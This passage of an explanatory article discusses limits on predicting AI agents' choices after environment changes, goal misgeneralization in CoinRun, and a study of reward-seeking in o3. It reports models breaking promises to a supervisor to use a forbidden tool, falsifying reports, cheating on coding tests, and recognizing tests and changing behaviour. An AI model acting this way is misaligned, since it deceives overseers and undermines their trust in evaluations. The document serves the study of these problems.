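The second drug makes no difference to the 40% of patients who already have high blood pressure, so the evaluator knows their outcomes. On treatment 1 they all recover, so $P_1(Z=1, Y=1) = 0.4$, where $Z=1$ means high blood pressure and $Y=1$ means recovery. On treatment 0 half recover, so $P_0(Z=1, Y=1)$ and $P_0(Z=1, Y=0)$ are both 0.2.

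Nobody has seen the other 60% of patients with high blood pressure, so the agent could believe anything about them. In the worst case for treatment 1, none of them would recover on it and all of them would recover on treatment 0. The recovery rates would then be 0.4 and $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, so

$$\Delta \ge P_1(Z=1,Y=1) + P_0(Z=1,Y=0) - 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 - 1 = -0.4.$$

The same reasoning gives the worst case for treatment 0. Its advantage over treatment 1 is at least

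$$P_0(Z=1,Y=1) + P_1(Z=1,Y=0) - 1 = 0.2 + 0 - 1 = -0.8.$$

So $\Delta$ lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and the evaluator can't rule out either treatment. The lower limit can't be raised, because $\Delta$ equals −0.4 in the second model in the table.

In this simple case, the range is centred on the difference the evaluator can observe, $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$. It extends 0.6 in each direction, which is the share of patients whose blood pressure will change. The evaluator can rule out a treatment only if the observed difference is larger than that share, which can happen only if more than half of the patients already have high blood pressure.

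Suppose instead that 90% of patients already had high blood pressure, and that 80% of them recovered on treatment 1 and 40% on treatment 0. After the change, at least 72% of all patients would recover on treatment 1 and at most 46% on treatment 0. Any grounded agent would then choose treatment 1.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the evaluator can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the evaluator can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the evaluator can rule out the dangerous decision.

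Their main theorem covers any change that sets some variables to fixed values $z$, when the agent observes $c$ before it decides. Suppose the agent took decision $d$ in every training case. Let $q_d$ be the share of cases in which $c$ and $z$ would both occur, $m_d$ the average utility in those cases, and $u_d$ the share of all cases in which $z$ would not occur. The evaluator can rule out decision $d^*$ if and only if some other decision $d$ satisfies

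$$\frac{m_d\,q_d}{q_d+u_d} \;>\; \frac{m_{d^*}\,q_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}{q_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}.$$

The left side is the lowest expected utility the agent could assign to $d$, and the right side is the highest it could assign to $d^*$. The denominators are needed because the evaluator doesn't know how often the agent expects to observe $c$ after the change. If no decision $d$ satisfies the inequality, then for each alternative to $d^*$ there are two internal models that fit all the data, one in which the alternative is better than $d^*$ and one in which it isn't.

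### More environments, vaguer changes and imperfect agents

Grounding the agent in a second environment where some of the planned changes have already happened can narrow the range but never widen it. Suppose the hospital will raise everyone's blood pressure and put everyone on a low-salt diet, and 20% of its current patients already meet both conditions. If the agent has also trained in a clinic where everyone follows that diet and 40% have high blood pressure, the unknown share falls from 80% to 60%. The evaluator can also combine the two environments, taking the worst case for one treatment from the first and the best case for the other from the second.

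Vague information about a change widens the range. The table shows how the limits in the medical example depend on what the evaluator knows.

| Situation | Treatment 1's advantage is at least | Treatment 0's advantage is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone will have high blood pressure | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The same, but the agent's beliefs may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| 90% of the new patients have high blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.56 | −1 |
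| Blood pressure will change in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |

The last row follows from a general theorem. If the agent knows only that something about a variable will change, an evaluator can learn nothing about its next choice from its past behaviour, however much data the evaluator has.

The third row describes a move to an older population, and its limits apply to patients with high blood pressure. In every 100 patients, at least 40 would recover on treatment 1 if their blood pressure were high. Up to 10 of those 40 could be the 10 new patients with low blood pressure, which leaves at least 30 recoveries among the other 90. At most 80 of the 90 would recover on treatment 0. The difference is $30/90 - 80/90$, or about −0.56. The limit of −1 in the other direction is looser than necessary because the formula behind it allows more than 100% of these patients to recover on treatment 1. Capping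 the rate at 100% gives −0.89.

In the second row, the agent's probabilities for events may be wrong by up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues estimated these limits by random sampling. The exact values are slightly lower, −0.6 and −0.9, because the first formula uses two probabilities that can each fall by 0.1, while one of the two in the second formula is already zero and cannot fall.

Real agents may also fail to notice small differences in utility. In the hospital where 90% of patients already had high blood pressure, treatment 1 was better by at least 0.26. An agent that ignores differences below 0.3 might still choose treatment 0.

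Knowledge of causal structure can greatly narrow the range. If the agent and the evaluator both knew that no hidden factor influenced both blood pressure and recovery, they could apply the recovery rates of patients with high blood pressure, 100% on treatment 1 and 50% on treatment 0, to everyone. The agent would then choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that the range also narrows under a weaker assumption, that the hidden influence disappears once another variable is known.

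### Whether the agent expects to cause harm

An evaluator may also want to know whether the agent expects its decisions to hurt anyone. Bellot and colleagues use a counterfactual definition of harm, in which a treatment harms a patient who does not recover on it but would have recovered on the baseline treatment.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the limits for such quantities. If a share $p_0$ of patients recover on the baseline and a share $p_1$ on the new treatment, the share harmed, $H$, satisfies

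$$\max(0,\; p_0 - p_1) \;\le\; H \;\le\; \min(p_0,\; 1 - p_1).$$

Bellot and colleagues print a formula with a different form, which gives the limits on the share of patients who would recover on either treatment.

In the training environment, treatment 1 raises recovery from 40% to 60%, so it harms between 0% and 40% of patients. Taking blood pressure into account narrows this range to between 0% and 20%, because everyone with high blood pressure recovers on treatment 1. An agent that gives everyone treatment 1 might therefore believe that the treatment harms nobody, or that it harms one patient in five. In both models in the table, it harms one patient in five, those of type 3.

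Whether an agent considers its decisions fair is even harder to infer. One definition measures fairness by how much the outcomes of people in one group would have changed if they had belonged to another. If 70% of the first group do well, the agent could believe that this change is anything from −0.7 to 0.3. The range always includes zero and has a width of 1, so the evaluator can never conclude that the agent considers its decisions unfair or close to fair.

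Bellot and colleagues also consider a measure of direct discrimination, which compares outcomes when someone sets the group from outside and holds everything else fixed. An agent's behaviour also limits the values this measure could take, but their formula shows that the range of possible values always includes zero and is at least 1 wide.

### When the goal is unknown too

So far the evaluator has known what the agent is trying to achieve. But training might have taught the medical agent to pursue its own measure of health, which usually agrees with the recorded one. Suppose the agent's measure agrees at least 90% of the time when the records show a recovery. The limits of −0.4 and −0.8 then become −0.64 and −0.82. If the evaluator doesn't know how the two measures are related, they can't rule anything out from the agent's behaviour.

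Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of what they called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward and always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

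In training, the goals "get the coin" and "go to the end" had led to the same actions, so an evaluator could not have used records of the agent's training play to tell which goal it had learned. The agent still missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it didn't ignore the coin completely.

The other experiments produced different mistakes. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and had trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

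Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But small variations don't always work. In a maze with cheese near one corner as the reward, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

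These results suggest that worst-case limits can be too pessimistic. Moving the coin in only 2% of levels would leave limits like those in the medical example almost as wide as possible, yet it changed the agent's behaviour greatly. The limits cover every internal model that fits the data, but training makes some models much more likely than others. An evaluator who knows what similar agents tend to learn can therefore often predict behaviour better than the limits alone would justify, but the maze example shows that this knowledge may not apply to the next agent.

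#### Models that side with their grader

Language models trained by reinforcement learning can acquire a more worrying goal, which is to get high scores from the automated process that grades their answers. This grader usually rewards what the developers want, and when it does, a model with that goal behaves exactly like one that tries to do what the developers intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two goals by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences. Both sets of documents described the preferences but not how AI models behave.

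Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, though it could complete its coding task only by using it. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
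|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version of o3 depended much more than the earlier one on its belief about what the grader rewards. An evaluator who tested only models that believed the grader rewards honesty would have concluded instead that further training had made o3 more trustworthy. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

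The researchers also taught models opposing preferences about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four versions of o3 and 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average. Their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against the leadership. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

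The method also gave sensible results for models whose training was known. It usually identified whether the researchers had trained a model to please the grader, the leadership or users, although it had trouble with the model trained to please users. In a model that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests, the grader's influence on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In a second such model, that influence rose only from 2 to 15 points.

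The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. Training on documents might also change more than the intended beliefs. Because the method needed a lot of adjustment to work, a negative result for a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't influence it.

### Evidence that narrows the range

#### Tests under intervention

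The most direct way to find out what an agent will do after a change is to make the change and watch. If the evaluator raises patients' blood pressure in a simulation and the agent chooses treatment 0, the agent doesn't have the first model in the table. But one choice shows only which treatment the agent prefers, and the evaluator can infer little from it about what the agent would do after a different change.

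Such a test assumes that the agent behaves as it would in real use. Højmark and colleagues give examples where this assumption fails. When the prompt stated that the grader and the users wanted different things, some models recognized that they were being tested, and one of them, GPT-5.5, then wrote the code that users would prefer. Partly for this reason, the researchers trained the models on documents to change their beliefs, though they warn that more capable models might come to recognize that too.

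The evaluator also has to choose the right changes to test. In CoinRun, moving the coin exposed the problem immediately, but only someone who suspected that its position mattered would have thought to move it.

#### Inspecting the internal model

An evaluator with access to the network could look for the agent's prediction of what happens to patients with low blood pressure if their blood pressure rises. This would distinguish the two medical models without a test in the new environment. The evaluator would need to find where the network represents this prediction and show, by intervening on that representation, that the prediction affects the agent's choice.

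Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic's reports on its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The second result is stronger evidence about the model's goals because it came from an intervention.

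Asking the agent what it would do is easier, but Bellot and colleagues caution that its answer may not match its actions. Language models that write out several moves of lookahead often choose a move as if they hadn't looked ahead.

#### Planning with an explicit model

Developers would not need to infer an agent's model if they gave it one that people can read. Bellot and colleagues cite two proposals of this kind. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which combines a world model, a precise specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that uses the model to check whether the AI's actions meet the specification. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain observations and answer questions with explicit uncertainty, but would have no goals of its own. It could estimate the risk of another agent's actions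 and block those that seem too dangerous.

In the medical example, an evaluator could use an explicit model to predict which treatment the agent will choose after the change, but not to establish that the choice is right, because both models fit the training data equally well. Dalrymple's proposal assumes that developers can build a model that is accurate about everything relevant to safety and can state in advance what counts as harm. A verifier that relied on the wrong medical model could approve the worse treatment.

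Bengio's more cautious proposal would keep several theories and give each a probability. But data from the training environment would never change the relative probability of the two medical models, which would depend on what the system assumed before it saw any data. The system could still block a decision that does badly under either model, if its theories included both. In this example, that could rule out both treatments, so the system would also need a safe alternative, such as asking a doctor.

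In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division of work for cars and robots. Their world model would predict the consequences of each action and pass its uncertainty and untested assumptions to a separate safety filter, which could accept, change or reject the action. For example, if a car's sensors can't show whether a pedestrian is about to step out, the car could creep forward for a better view before turning.

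This design is still conceptual. Ma and colleagues say that claims about untried actions still need explicit causal assumptions, and that better-calibrated probabilities can't reveal a hazard the model can't represent. The filter therefore has to check whether its assumptions still hold while the car is driving, and the car needs a safe fallback for when they don't.
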